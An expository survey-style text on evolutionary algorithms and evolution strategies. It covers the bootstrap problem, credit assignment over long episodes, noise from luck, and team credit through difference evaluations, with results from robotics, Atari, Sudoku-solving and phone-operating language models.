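A better algorithm can only partly make up for a bad score. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* reports that Needle and Trap problems both have a "black-box complexity" of (2ⁿ + 1)/2, which is about 540 million for n = 30. This is the average number of evaluations that the best possible search method needs if it doesn't know which string is the target. Blind guessing needs the same number if it never repeats a guess.

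On Trap, the (1+1) algorithm is far worse than that, but a different algorithm does help. Doerr cites a version that draws its mutation rate at random, so it occasionally makes very large changes. It needs at most on the order of n^β × 2ⁿ evaluations on any function, where β is a constant above 1. Large mutations can therefore avoid most of the extra evaluations caused by a deceptive score, but they can't reduce the total below what a flat score requires. That takes a more informative score or a better starting point than random.

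These figures are not forecasts for real agents, because a neural network has continuous parameters, many different settings may do the task, and most real scores are noisy. The ordering of the three cases should still carry over, because it depends only on whether the scores of failed attempts rise as the attempts get closer to success, fall, or do neither.

### Robots that could not start, and robots that got stuck

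Nelson, Grant and colleagues faced this problem in *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, where they evolved robots to play Capture the Flag in a maze. A team wins when one of its robots gets close enough to the other team's goal. They wanted to score controllers only on wins, so that human ideas about how to play would not limit the result. But they note that the first controllers often cannot complete the task, and then scoring on wins creates no selective pressure. Mouret and Doncieux (2009) describe the problem similarly and propose selecting for varied behaviour until some individual scores.

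Nelson and colleagues instead used a two-mode fitness function, which scored distance travelled until a controller won a game. Progress could still be slow. In a run on only the hardest maze, no controller won both of its games in a tournament before generation 100. The population's total wins kept rising for another 200 generations, so the slow start did not mean that the task was impossible.

Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, looked for the simplest task on which ordinary evolution fails. They combined two easy tasks that conflict. An agent moves along a row of cells whose quality rises from one end to the other, and it senses the quality of the cells to its left and right. It has to move uphill, toward higher quality, until the quality rises above a threshold, then downhill until it falls below a lower threshold, then uphill again, and so on. A few lines of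 code can solve this task, which they called "Wankelmut", after the German word for fickleness.

They used a genetic algorithm with 150 networks and 300 generations, or 45,000 evaluations per run. They tried two kinds of network and four fitness functions, with thirty runs per setting, and never got the intended behaviour. The failures differed:

- With one point per correct switch of direction, the networks learned a fixed back-and-forth route that scored very well. When Schmickl and colleagues reversed the slope, the agents set off in the wrong direction and later stopped oscillating. Testing every network on both slopes and counting the worse result did not produce the intended behaviour either.
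- With a reward at every step for being in the right area, the agents stopped just short of the threshold and stayed there. They collected the reward for high ground without triggering the switch, and outscored the hand-written solution.
- With points for switches plus a small reward for position, the simpler networks learned to go uphill and turn round once, but never turned back. The other type oscillated quickly without regard to its sensors.

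This is only partly the bootstrap problem, because the agents did earn points and, in the second case, the score was misspecified. But Schmickl and colleagues identify a similar difficulty later in evolution, which they compare to the chicken and the egg. For an agent that already walks uphill, a second way of walking is useless without a mechanism for switching direction, and vice versa. The agent must acquire both at once before its score improves, so it faces a small Needle problem partway through a task that had seemed to be going well.

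To check that the network was capable of the task, they also set one network's weights by hand so that it solved the task imperfectly. They then evolved it, and it reached optimal behaviour. Small mutations could therefore refine an imperfect solution, but evolution could not find a solution from a random start.

Schmickl and colleagues go further and claim that any evolutionary method will fail on this task unless it encourages networks to form separate modules or protects parts that already work. Their experiments don't establish that, because they tested only one genetic algorithm, without crossover, on small networks and with a modest budget. They also acknowledge that their explanation, that learning to walk downhill destroys the ability to walk uphill, is speculation.

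### When improvements run out later

Language models tuned by evolution start from trained weights, so their first generation is usually in a better position than that of a randomly initialized robot. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search can start from very little success and still stall later. Its system, MobileSpec, adapts a language model on a phone using evolution strategies (ES). One test task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

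ES over all parameters raised the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent on the test problems. The number of attempts in each iteration may explain how it overcame the apparent bootstrap problem. A success rate of 0.1 per cent yields about one correct answer per 1,000 attempts. Training used 200 problems and 30 perturbed models per iteration, so if every model attempts every problem, the 6,000 attempts yield about six correct answers. Even without credit for partial success, some models would probably score higher than others.

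The stall appeared in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At each iteration, Tan and colleagues counted how many of the 30 perturbed models scored better than the unperturbed one. From iteration 50 on, none did under full-parameter ES. The same happened under LoRA-ES, which leaves the original weights alone and perturbs small added matrices. Their own method, FuRA-S, kept finding improvements through iteration 125. The number of values it perturbs is only about 0.03 per cent of the model's parameter count, and they are chosen so that the changes resemble those made by reinforcement learning.

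In a separate test, 70.8 per cent of random perturbations to all the weights improved the untrained model's score. For the model that FuRA-S had reached by iteration 100, only 1.0 per cent did, and no LoRA perturbation did.

Tan and colleagues argue that once this fraction approaches zero, the update carries little signal and learning slows. In a genetic algorithm with elitism, the best score cannot rise at all unless a child beats the best individual. An ES can still make progress, because it compares the perturbed policies with each other, and none of them has to beat the centre. Suppose fitness peaks at θ = 0.52 and falls off on both sides, so that θ = 0.5 scores 9.9 while the two test policies at 0.6 and 0.4 score 8.4 and 6.4. Neither beats 9.9, but the difference between them still moves θ towards 0.6, and with a small enough learning rate, θ lands closer to the peak.

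This may be why the stall did less damage than one would expect. In the main comparison on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, full-parameter ES reached 36.7 per cent accuracy, FuRA-S 37.0 and LoRA-ES 34.7. On the two larger models, full-parameter ES beat FuRA-S by more than two percentage points. A fraction of zero is therefore a warning that random perturbations have stopped finding better models, but it doesn't predict final accuracy well.

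### Reading the fraction

Recording the fraction of perturbations that improve the score takes only one extra evaluation per generation, that of the unperturbed policy on the same problems or starting positions. The fraction is more informative when recorded with the fractions that tie and that score worse. If all perturbed policies tie with the unperturbed one, the score is flat, as in the bootstrap problem. If nearly all score worse, the policy is at or near a local optimum, which could be a good solution or a poor one, such as a car that stays parked.

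The fraction of perturbations that help depends on their size. Near a peak, large random changes nearly always do harm, but much smaller ones might still help, so a researcher who sees the fraction fall can try a smaller σ before giving up. On a task scored only as success or failure, smaller perturbations may just produce more ties. Tan and colleagues made their comparison fair by scaling each method's perturbations to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

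A single bad generation can also mislead because the sample is small. Zero improvements out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent. Tan and colleagues observed zero out of 30 for 75 generations in a row, between iterations 50 and 125, which puts the average rate below roughly 0.15 per cent.

A high fraction of improving perturbations can also be misleading. On the continuous mountain car, a policy that pushes with constant force scores better whenever a perturbation makes it push less, which happens about half the time. The search therefore appears to be working by this measure until the car has almost stopped.

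## Does scoring whole episodes avoid the credit assignment problem?

When some policies outscore others, it can be unclear which of their actions earned the higher scores. An evolutionary algorithm avoids this question by scoring each policy as a whole. Milano and Nolfi conclude that evolutionary algorithms do not suffer from delayed rewards, which they call sparse.

The evidence mostly supports the claim that scoring whole episodes avoids the credit assignment problem when rewards are delayed. But an algorithm that doesn't identify which action earned the reward must still identify which changes to the policy were improvements, using only one number per episode.

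### Why long episodes make policy gradients noisy

Suppose an agent takes T actions and ends the episode with a total reward R. From that one episode, the simplest policy-gradient method and ES estimate the gradient as follows:

policy gradient: (R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

ES: (R − b) × ε/σ

Here b is a baseline, such as the average total reward, so R − b is positive when an episode goes better than usual. Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates, which measures how widely they scatter from episode to episode. They assume that R depends only weakly on any single action, that the baseline is good, and that both methods explore about equally, so that R varies by the same amount in each. The two factors in each product are then nearly independent and average about zero, so the variance of the product is roughly the product of the variances:

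Var(policy gradient) ≈ Var(R) × T × v

Var(ES) ≈ Var(R) × 1/σ²

Each action's term has variance v, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add, so T actions give a total variance of Tv. ES draws one perturbation for the whole episode, so its variance does not depend on T.

For example, suppose the fetching robot has a single parameter that sets the probability of turning left rather than right, and both are equally likely. In the usual (logistic) form of such a policy, each action's term is +½ or −½, which gives v = ¼. The policy-gradient sum of 600 terms in a sixty-second episode then has a variance of 150, while the ES term has a variance of 100 with σ = 0.1. The policy-gradient variance would be only 10 in a four-second episode and 1,500 in a ten-minute one. ES therefore has no advantage in short episodes, and the length at which it gains one depends on σ.

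Policy-gradient methods can reduce the noise by discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives 600 steps after an action counts for about 0.2 per cent of its value. These methods can also learn a value function, which predicts future reward, and judge each action by how the prediction changes soon afterwards. Salimans and colleagues point out that discounting can bias the estimate if actions have lasting effects, and that a value function can do so if its predictions are wrong. They recommend ES for tasks with long episodes, lasting effects and no good value estimates.

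Salimans and colleagues also tested whether the number of decisions affects ES. Atari agents usually choose an action once every few frames. The researchers used ES to train Pong agents that chose an action every one, two, three or four frames, which changed the number of decisions per game by up to a factor of four. The learning curves looked much the same, and each run converged after around 100 updates. However, Pong is an easy game, and they did not test a policy-gradient method for comparison.

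### Choosing a partner when most refuse

The partner-choice experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues does include one. The agent meets one potential partner per time step, and each is willing to cooperate with probability p. The agent and the partner each announce how much they will invest, then decide whether to accept the other. If both accept, the agent receives

5x + 5y − x²/2

where x is its own investment and y the partner's, and the episode ends. If they don't agree, the agent gets nothing and meets the next partner.

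The 31 kinds of willing partner had fixed investments from 0 to 15 in steps of 0.5, and each accepted only an agent that invested at least as much as it did. The best plan is to invest 10 and wait for a partner who also invests 10, which gives a payoff of 50.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared CMA-ES with two versions of PPO. The small version used a choice network with three hidden neurons, like the one CMA-ES evolved, and the deep version had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They ran each method 24 times for 200,000 episodes, without discounting. When every partner was willing (p = 1), the final policies scored about the same, with medians of 47.6 for CMA-ES, 47.0 for deep PPO and 45.6 for small PPO. CMA-ES converged fastest but was slightly less reliable, since only 20 of its 24 runs scored above 40, compared with 23 for small PPO.

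With p = 0.1, CMA-ES averaged 46.2 points, deep PPO 35.7 and small PPO 24.9. Many of the small PPO policies had learned to cooperate but accepted any partner, which limits an agent to an average of at most about 28 points, reached by investing 7.5. The CMA-ES policies invested close to 10 and waited for partners who did the same, whatever the value of p.

The result depends on how the episode length was set. Ecoffet and colleagues set the time limit to 100/p steps, so an episode could last 100 steps at p = 1 and 1,000 at p = 0.1, and the expected number of willing partners stayed at 100. An agent that waits for a partner investing exactly 10 would then go without one in about 4 per cent of episodes. If the limit had stayed at 100 steps, this would have happened in about 72 per cent of episodes at p = 0.1, and the best policy would have had to be less demanding. The experiment therefore shows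 that CMA-ES can ignore many irrelevant steps, but not that it can manage with fewer useful ones.

PPO also learned from batches of 4,000 steps, so at p = 0.1 a batch contained about 400 willing partners instead of 4,000, while CMA-ES updated after every 14 episodes, however long they were. Ecoffet and colleagues say that batch size made little difference when they tuned PPO, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But it is another form of the same weakness, because most of PPO's steps gave it nothing to learn from.

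### From actions to parameters

Evolution doesn't have to divide credit among actions, but it does have to divide it among parameters. Suppose fitness is the sum of equal contributions from 600 parameters, raising any of them would help, and every perturbation moves each parameter up or down at random by the same amount. To test whether raising the first parameter helps, ES in effect compares the policies in which that parameter went up with those in which it went down. The other 599 parameters also changed, and their effects add noise to the comparison.

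With 30 perturbations, this noise is about 4.5 times as large as the effect of the first parameter, so the update moves that parameter in the right direction only 59 per cent of the time. The same is true of each of the other parameters. Fitness still rises on average if the step is small, even though about 41 per cent of the changes are for the worse. Reducing the noise to the size of the effect would take about 600 perturbations. A genetic algorithm has a similar problem, because a child made by mutation inherits its parent's bad habits along with the good ones.

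Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that ES resembles a method that measures slopes in randomly chosen directions, and that for general non-smooth problems the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But they argue that the difficulty depends on how many independent things the search has to get right, not on the raw parameter count. For example, if we feed a linear model every input twice, it has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once we halve the noise and the learning rate. On Atari, they got slightly better results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

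Tan and colleagues describe a phone-operating agent that runs into this difficulty. When asked to reply to a post on the social network Mastodon, it often searches for the text of the post, which the server does not index, instead of the author's account. It then scrolls until it runs out of steps. A perturbed model that searches for the account but makes a mistake later scores the same as one that searched for the text. Tan and colleagues therefore score individual steps as well, which gives up some of the simplicity of whole-episode scoring.

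### How much one score can convey

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that credit assignment is hard when information is scarce, and that sparse rewards alone do not make it hard. In their example, adding the same positive constant to every reward gives the agent a reward at every step, so rewards are no longer sparse, but it is no easier to learn which actions are good.

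They propose measuring how much information an agent's actions carry about its later rewards. For each situation, they compare the distribution of returns after a particular action with the distribution of returns across all the actions the policy might take there, then average the difference over the situations and actions that occur. If the result is close to zero for every policy the agent might start with, they call the task information-sparse.

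Arumugam and colleagues are writing about reinforcement learning, but their example also works for evolution. In episodes of fixed length, a constant reward per step raises every policy's fitness by the same amount, so selection works exactly as it did before. (If an agent can end the episode early, the constant is no longer harmless, because it pays the agent to keep the episode going.)

For evolution, the corresponding question is how much information the fitness carries about the parameters. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per episode, and only when half the episodes succeed. The limit falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 per cent, 0.08 at 1 per cent and about 0.01 at 0.1 per cent. A graded score can carry more. If thirty policies all get different scores, their order carries up to 108 bits, compared with at most 30 for thirty pass-or-fail results. Some of the variation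 in scores comes from luck, so the actual information about the parameters is less than these limits.

A method that uses only the total reward discards the 600 observations and 600 actions in the fetching robot's episode. Even when the episode fails, that data might show that the robot found the gap in the wall but dropped the ball.

### When luck hides skill

Luck was enough to stop an ES from learning Slime Volley, a simulated volleyball game. Milano and Nolfi trained an agent to play it against an opponent with a fixed policy. Each player tries to land the ball on the other side of the net, and the game launches the ball in a random direction at a random speed. Early in training, when the agent can hardly hit the ball, its score depends mainly on how often the ball starts off towards its own side. An ES therefore tends to follow the perturbations that happened to get easy launches.

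PPO quickly learned to play well, while the ES failed. Milano and Nolfi attribute this to PPO's use of advantages, which compare each result with the reward PPO predicted for the situation. If the ball is falling out of reach, PPO predicts a bad result, so losing the point does not count heavily against the agent's actions. This filters out much of the luck if the predictions are accurate.

They then launched the ball in every second episode at the same speed as in the previous episode but in the opposite direction, so both sides received equally difficult balls. The situations were as varied as before, but the ES now learned to play.

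Milano and Nolfi also changed the algorithm. Their ES tests policies in pairs, adding a set of random numbers to the parameters to make one policy and subtracting the same numbers to make the other. Normally the two policies face different random conditions, so part of the difference between their scores is luck. Milano and Nolfi gave both policies the same conditions, so an easy launch raises both scores and largely cancels out when the algorithm compares them. Over ten runs, this did significantly better than the standard ES. They report this comparison only for the game with balanced launches, so it is unclear whether this change alone would have been enough in the original game.

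Giving both members of a pair the same conditions takes no extra effort in a simulator, so there is little reason not to do it. It is harder with physical robots or human opponents. It removes only the luck from the starting conditions and other random events that the simulator can repeat. If two policies act differently and reach different situations, later luck can still affect them differently.

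### Skiing and other old Atari scores

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and the game penalises missed gates only at the end of the run. A policy-gradient method has to trace the penalty back to much earlier turns, whereas ES uses only the run's total score. The game therefore looks well suited to evolution.

The scores that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017 don't support this. A3C and A2C are policy-gradient methods with a learned value function. HyperNEAT evolves its networks with a genetic algorithm.

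| Game | ES | HyperNEAT | A3C | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing (closer to zero is better) | −15,442.5 | −7,983.6 | −13,700.0 | −15,245.8 |
| Freeway | 31.0 | 29.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Venture | 760.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |

These results are old and come from methods with different networks and training budgets, so small differences mean little. But on Skiing, ES had the worst score in the table and HyperNEAT by far the best, although both score whole episodes. Ignoring the timing of the penalty was evidently not enough to do well. A policy that misses one fewer gate improves its score by the same amount whether the penalty comes immediately or at the end, but ES still has to find a perturbation that corrects one turn without spoiling the others.

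Freeway shows an advantage of evolution. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the other side. Random presses of "up" and "down" rarely take it all the way across, while holding "up" does so repeatedly. Some perturbed networks take the same action whatever is on the screen, which was a problem for Salimans and colleagues in some other games but probably helps here. Searching over parameters can therefore help an agent reach its first reward if a simple, persistent rule is enough. DQN, a reinforcement learning method that learns the value of each action, scored 25.8, so the advantage isn't exclusive to evolution.

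Across all 51 games, ES did better than A3C on 23 and worse on 28. Both used about the same amount of computation, but ES played about three times as many frames. If credit assignment over time had been the main obstacle in these games, ES would probably have won more of them. Salimans and colleagues say that discounting, which works when the effects of actions are short-lived, has been critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari.

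### Language models that act for many turns

The question arises again with language models, because researchers often grade only the finished answer. Qiu and colleagues tuned billions of parameters with thirty perturbations, which would have been far too few if every parameter had mattered independently. Their success suggests that improving a trained model requires far fewer independent changes than its parameter count implies.

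Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic ESOpt* that Qiu and colleagues matched or exceeded GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method, in sample efficiency and stability. But they judge that overall, on tasks with a single answer, ES needs less memory than reinforcement learning but performs slightly worse.

Testing more perturbations also reduces the noise, and a population a hundred times larger reduces it tenfold. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which, according to Tan and colleagues, scales ES to large populations by using low-rank perturbations. These are changes to a weight matrix that can be built from much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation consists of nearly 17 million random numbers, while the simplest low-rank one is the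 product of two lists of 4,096 numbers. Larger populations reduce the noise in the estimate but don't change the reward.

Zheng and colleagues argue that ES is especially useful when a language model acts over many turns. In their main test, they blanked out 5, 10 or 15 cells of a completed Sudoku grid and let a 4-billion-parameter model fill in at most one cell per turn. The model received a reward only at the end, and only for a complete solution. With 15 blank cells, it had up to 45 turns, which left room for invalid or wasted moves.

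They compared ES with PPO and GRPO. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and assigns the resulting advantage to every action in that attempt. GRPO therefore also scores whole episodes, but it attaches the score to the actions, while ES attaches it to a perturbation of the parameters.

| Method | 5 blank cells | 10 blank cells | 15 blank cells |
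|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| ES, constant σ | 85.4% | 55.2% | 42.7% |
| Agentic ESOpt (ES, shrinking σ) | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best with 5 blank cells, GRPO with 10 and Agentic ESOpt with 15, as expected from the variance argument. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse to its value function, which failed to learn anything reliable from a single reward at the end. GRPO's attempts usually ran to the 45-turn limit early in training, while the ES agent stayed close to the minimum number of turns and finished with an average of 15.4.

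But most of the lead over GRPO in the hardest setting came from shrinking σ during training. With constant σ, ES beat GRPO by only about 2 percentage points, less than one puzzle in an evaluation set of 32. Shrinking σ added another 10 points. The two GRPO settings, which differed in how randomly the model chose its words during training, also finished about 10 points apart. The three evaluation runs behind each figure test the same trained model, so they give little indication of how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The crossover between methods is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it.

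Zheng and colleagues also tested 4-billion-parameter models that used tools to solve mathematics problems or answer questions about documents, usually over more than ten turns. ES beat GRPO by an average of 8.3 points across three test sets. This supports ES as a practical method, although these tasks don't isolate the effect of episode length as Sudoku does.

Population size mattered a great deal for the smaller of the two models. With 15 blank cells and constant σ, the 4-billion-parameter model finished with a success rate of about 3 per cent when the population was 8, which was worse than before training. With a population of 16, it reached 23 per cent. The 9-billion-parameter model finished at 30 per cent with either population. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more of the random changes to a stronger model are informative, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

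Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language-model agents with long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They found that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, whether the work concerns planning, memory, training or evaluation. Researchers generally respond by adding feedback on individual steps. The finding is compatible with the variance argument, which concerns the noise that T action terms add to an estimate. A longer task can also make success rarer, which makes the score less informative for both kinds of method.

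### Rewards that no policy reaches

In all the experiments where whole-episode scoring did well, some early policies could already earn a reward. Willing partners appeared in Ecoffet and colleagues' experiment whatever the agent did, and the untrained Sudoku model solved about 10% of puzzles with 15 blank cells.

The Sudoku figures give an idea of how quickly this could change. A 10.4 per cent success rate over 15 blank cells corresponds to filling each cell correctly 86 per cent of the time. At the same accuracy, the model would solve a puzzle with 45 blank cells only about once in 900 attempts. The real success rate would probably be lower, because accuracy per cell was already falling as the number of blanks rose. Even at one in 900, if 32 perturbed models each made one attempt, all of them would fail 96 per cent of the time.

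When every episode gets the same score, Var(R) is zero, so the ES estimate has no noise, but it also has no signal, as in the bootstrap problem. If more attempts produced a success, ES could use it no matter how late in the episode the reward came. Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Montezuma's Revenge for a billion frames, and it still scored zero.

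## Can credit be given to single actions, team members or ancestors?

A single score per episode doesn't show which actions, team members or ancestors contributed to a success, but an evolutionary algorithm can often learn more by making comparisons. Many policies attempt the same task in each generation, and they often reach the same situation and act differently, so the algorithm can compare the scores of policies that chose different actions. It can also compare a team with the same team minus one member, or an agent's descendants with those of its rivals. Comparing actions or lineages requires only scores that the agents have already received, but comparing teams also requires measuring or estimating the smaller team's score. None of these comparisons help if every score is zero.

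### Crediting an action by comparing it with others on the same screen

The phone-operating agents that Tan and colleagues trained act for up to 30 steps before they get a reward. To score the individual steps, the researchers adapted GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares actions taken from the same state, so that it pools the attempts of all the perturbed models in an ES iteration. The calculation has four steps:

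1. Each action receives the reward of its episode, multiplied by 0.95 for every step that came after it. In a successful 12-step episode with a reward of 1, the last action gets 1 and the first gets 0.57.
2. The program groups actions taken on nearly identical screens. It reduces each screenshot to 256 bits that record where the image gets lighter or darker, and counts two screens as the same if they differ in at most ten bits.
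3. Within each group g, it calculates V(g), the average return of all the actions, and Q(g, a), the average return of those that did a. The credit for doing a on that screen is Q(g, a) − V(g).
4. It adds up the credits for all the actions in an episode and averages the totals over the model's episodes. The result is the model's fitness.

For example, suppose six perturbed models each try once to reply to a post on Mastodon. For simplicity, we ignore the discount of 0.95. Models 1, 2 and 3 search for the author's account, find the post and tap "reply". Models 1 and 2 succeed, but the app stalls for model 3, which runs out of steps. Models 4, 5 and 6 search for the text of the post, which doesn't work.

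Two of the six attempts succeeded, so V for the search screen is 1/3. Two of the three models that searched for the account succeeded, so the credit for that action is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. The credit for searching for the text is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. On the next screen, models 1 to 3 all tapped "reply", so Q equals V and the credit for that action is 0.

| Models | Searched for | Result | Episode reward | Step-wise fitness |
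|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | account | success | 1 | +1/3 |
| 3 | account | app stalled | 0 | +1/3 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | text | failure | 0 | −1/3 |

The episode reward gives model 3 the same score as the models that searched for the text, but the step-wise fitness gives it the same score as the successful models, because their results show that its search was a good move.

This works because model 3 was unlucky. If it had failed by tapping "share" instead of "reply", that tap would have cost it 2/3, and its total would have been −1/3, the same as for the models that searched for the text. Tan and colleagues note that the sum approximates a model's return relative to the population's average, so the credits for good and bad actions cancel out much as they do in an episode score. The ES still receives only one number per model. The main benefit of the step-wise fitness is therefore that it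 filters out luck, and it doesn't tell the ES which actions to keep. (A mistake on a screen that only one episode reached costs nothing, because there is nothing to compare it with.)

### The phone-use results

Tan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a 2-billion-parameter model. Training ran for up to 15 iterations per task. In each iteration, 16 perturbed models made four attempts apiece, for up to 960 episodes per task. The researchers then ran each trained model on 64 new episodes.

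| Task | Untrained | Episode reward | Step-wise fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a Mastodon post | 23.4% | 79.7% | 89.1% |
| Set an alarm from an event in an email | 9.4% | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| Text a contact for a ride | 6.2% | 14.1% | 98.4% |
| Follow a Mastodon account | 23.4% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Post a Mastodon poll | 9.4% | 20.3% | 68.8% |

On the ride request, the model trained with step-wise fitness succeeded in 63 of 64 episodes, compared with 9 for the model trained on episode rewards. The gain on the poll was also large. On the first two tasks, the results differed by only six and five episodes, which could be luck. On the fourth task, both methods improved on the untrained model by the same amount.

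The two methods also differed in how the models chose their actions, which weakens the comparison. With step-wise fitness, the perturbed models always produced their most probable output. With episode rewards, they sampled their output with some randomness, which could have made the episode scores noisier. Tan and colleagues reduced this noise by giving all the models the same random numbers, but part of the gap may still come from the sampling. The table also gives only one success rate per method and task, so it doesn't show how much the rate would vary if the training were repeated.

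Even without sampling, the same model could succeed in one episode and fail in the next because loading times in the simulated phone varied. In the first iteration, each model succeeded in zero to three of its four attempts. A method that pools 64 attempts should be less affected by this randomness than one that scores each model on four.

The untrained model succeeded in 6.2 per cent of episodes on the hardest task, or about four of the first 64 attempts. Without any reward, every Q and V would have been zero. The method also needs different episodes to pass through the same situations. In an average iteration, 76 of the 136 groups of screens appeared in at least two episodes, and about half of all steps received a credit other than zero. A walking robot rarely returns to the same position and speed, so a similar method would have to treat loosely similar situations as the same. It would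 then risk comparing actions that were right in one situation and wrong in the other.

Dividing credit more finely can also worsen results. *AEL* (2026) evolves an agent's harness, the tools and instructions around a language model, and compares several ways of dividing credit. In a first study, uniform credit scored 1.96, while the more elaborate schemes scored 1.87, 1.51 and 1.29. After the researchers fixed errors in the credit system, uniform credit scored 2.13 and the two elaborate schemes they retested scored below zero. They suggest that one of the errors had been helping these schemes by accident. Credits are estimated from noisy results, and an algorithm that relies on bad estimates can do worse than one that shares credit equally.

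### Letting a population teach a gradient learner

Another way to use what happens within an episode is to train a network to predict future rewards. In *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, Khadka and Tumer (2018) combined a genetic algorithm with DDPG, the reinforcement learning method discussed earlier with the mountain car. They called the system evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL). The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes it as the first combination of evolution and deep reinforcement learning.

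ERL evolves a population of ten policies in the usual way, by the total reward of their episodes. But it also stores every step of every episode in a buffer, as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, on random samples from this buffer. The critic's prediction for an action should match

reward + γ × (predicted future reward from the next situation)

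where γ is the discount. The learner's own policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. DDPG can learn from records of other policies' behaviour, so nothing the population does goes to waste.

Every few generations, the algorithm copies the learner's network over the weakest member of the population. The copy becomes a parent and spreads its parameters if it scores well, but selection removes it if it scores badly, so a failed learner does little harm.

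Khadka and Tumer illustrated the advantage with a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to balance upright. With a reward at every step, DDPG and ERL both solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while the genetic algorithm needed about 22,000. They then withheld all rewards until the end of the episode, which could be 1,000 steps long. The genetic algorithm again needed about 22,000 episodes, because the delay did not change its scores. DDPG never solved the task, but ERL did within 10,000 episodes.

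They attribute ERL's success to the contents of the buffer. Selection favours policies with high total rewards, so more and more of the records come from good episodes. ERL learned more slowly with delayed rewards than with immediate ones, but it could still learn because policies that balanced the pendulum for longer earned higher total rewards.

*Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025), a later hybrid, trains a master policy on the whole population's experience. It weights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the master would have been to take it than the policy that did. *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy* (2025) applies another hybrid to dialogue systems. This method decides during training when to inject the best individuals into the evolving population.

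*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while evolution improves its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. The model writes new prompts by reflecting on how earlier ones performed. The attempts used for reinforcement learning also determine each prompt's fitness, so evolution requires no separate trials.

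Because the weights keep improving during training, a mediocre prompt tested late may get a higher success rate than a good one tested early. The method therefore ranks prompts against others from the same iteration and uses TrueSkill, a rating system developed for matching players in online games, to combine these rankings. A prompt then gets little credit for improvements that came from the weights.

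*Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) cites reviews that found hybrids, which run two learning methods together, harder to schedule and prone to drift. It instead uses PPO first to find a good region, then an ES to make small improvements there. That order makes sense if PPO can find a good region on its own. On a task like the delayed pendulum, where DDPG failed, the gradient learner might need the population's help from the start.

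### Why an idle team member can score well

Tumer, then at NASA, treated assigning credit to agents in a team and to time steps in an episode as equivalent problems. In both cases, many contributors produce one result.

Suppose a team of three robots fetches balls and gets a point for each ball on the mat. Robot A brings three balls, robot B brings two and robot C never moves. If each robot's fitness is the team's score, C gets 5 points, the same as A.

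This does harm mainly when candidates for C's place have different partners, as they usually do. With the same partners, a candidate that brought one ball would raise the team's score to 6 and beat the idle one. But in cooperative coevolution, as *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) describes it, each place in the team has its own population, and the algorithm forms teams by drawing at random from each. An idle C with good partners gets 5 points, while a C that brings one ball gets only 2 if its partners bring one between them. Selection then favours the idle robot, and any penalty for using energy increases its advantage.

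That paper's remedy is to test each candidate in several random teams. Suppose the partners' contribution roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two balls, and the busy candidate always adds one. If each candidate plays in one team, the busy one outscores the idle one only about 64 per cent of the time. Averaging each candidate's results over eight teams raises this to about 84 per cent, but takes eight times as many trials. Giving all the candidates the same partners would also remove this noise, but selection would then favour candidates that suit those partners.

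### Subtracting the team's score without the agent

A difference evaluation removes the partners' contribution directly. If G is the team's score, agent i's fitness is

Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without agent i)

In the example, the team would still have scored 5 without C, so C's fitness is 0. Without A, it would have scored 2, so A's fitness is 3, and by the same calculation B's is 2. If C had stood in the gap in the wall and kept the others from bringing a sixth ball, the team would have scored 6 without C, and C's fitness would be −1. An idle robot therefore has a higher fitness than one that gets in the way but a lower fitness than one that helps.

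The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if the partners' behaviour is fixed, any change that raises agent i's fitness by one point also raises the team's score by one point. The evaluation therefore doesn't reward an agent for pursuing its own points at the team's expense.

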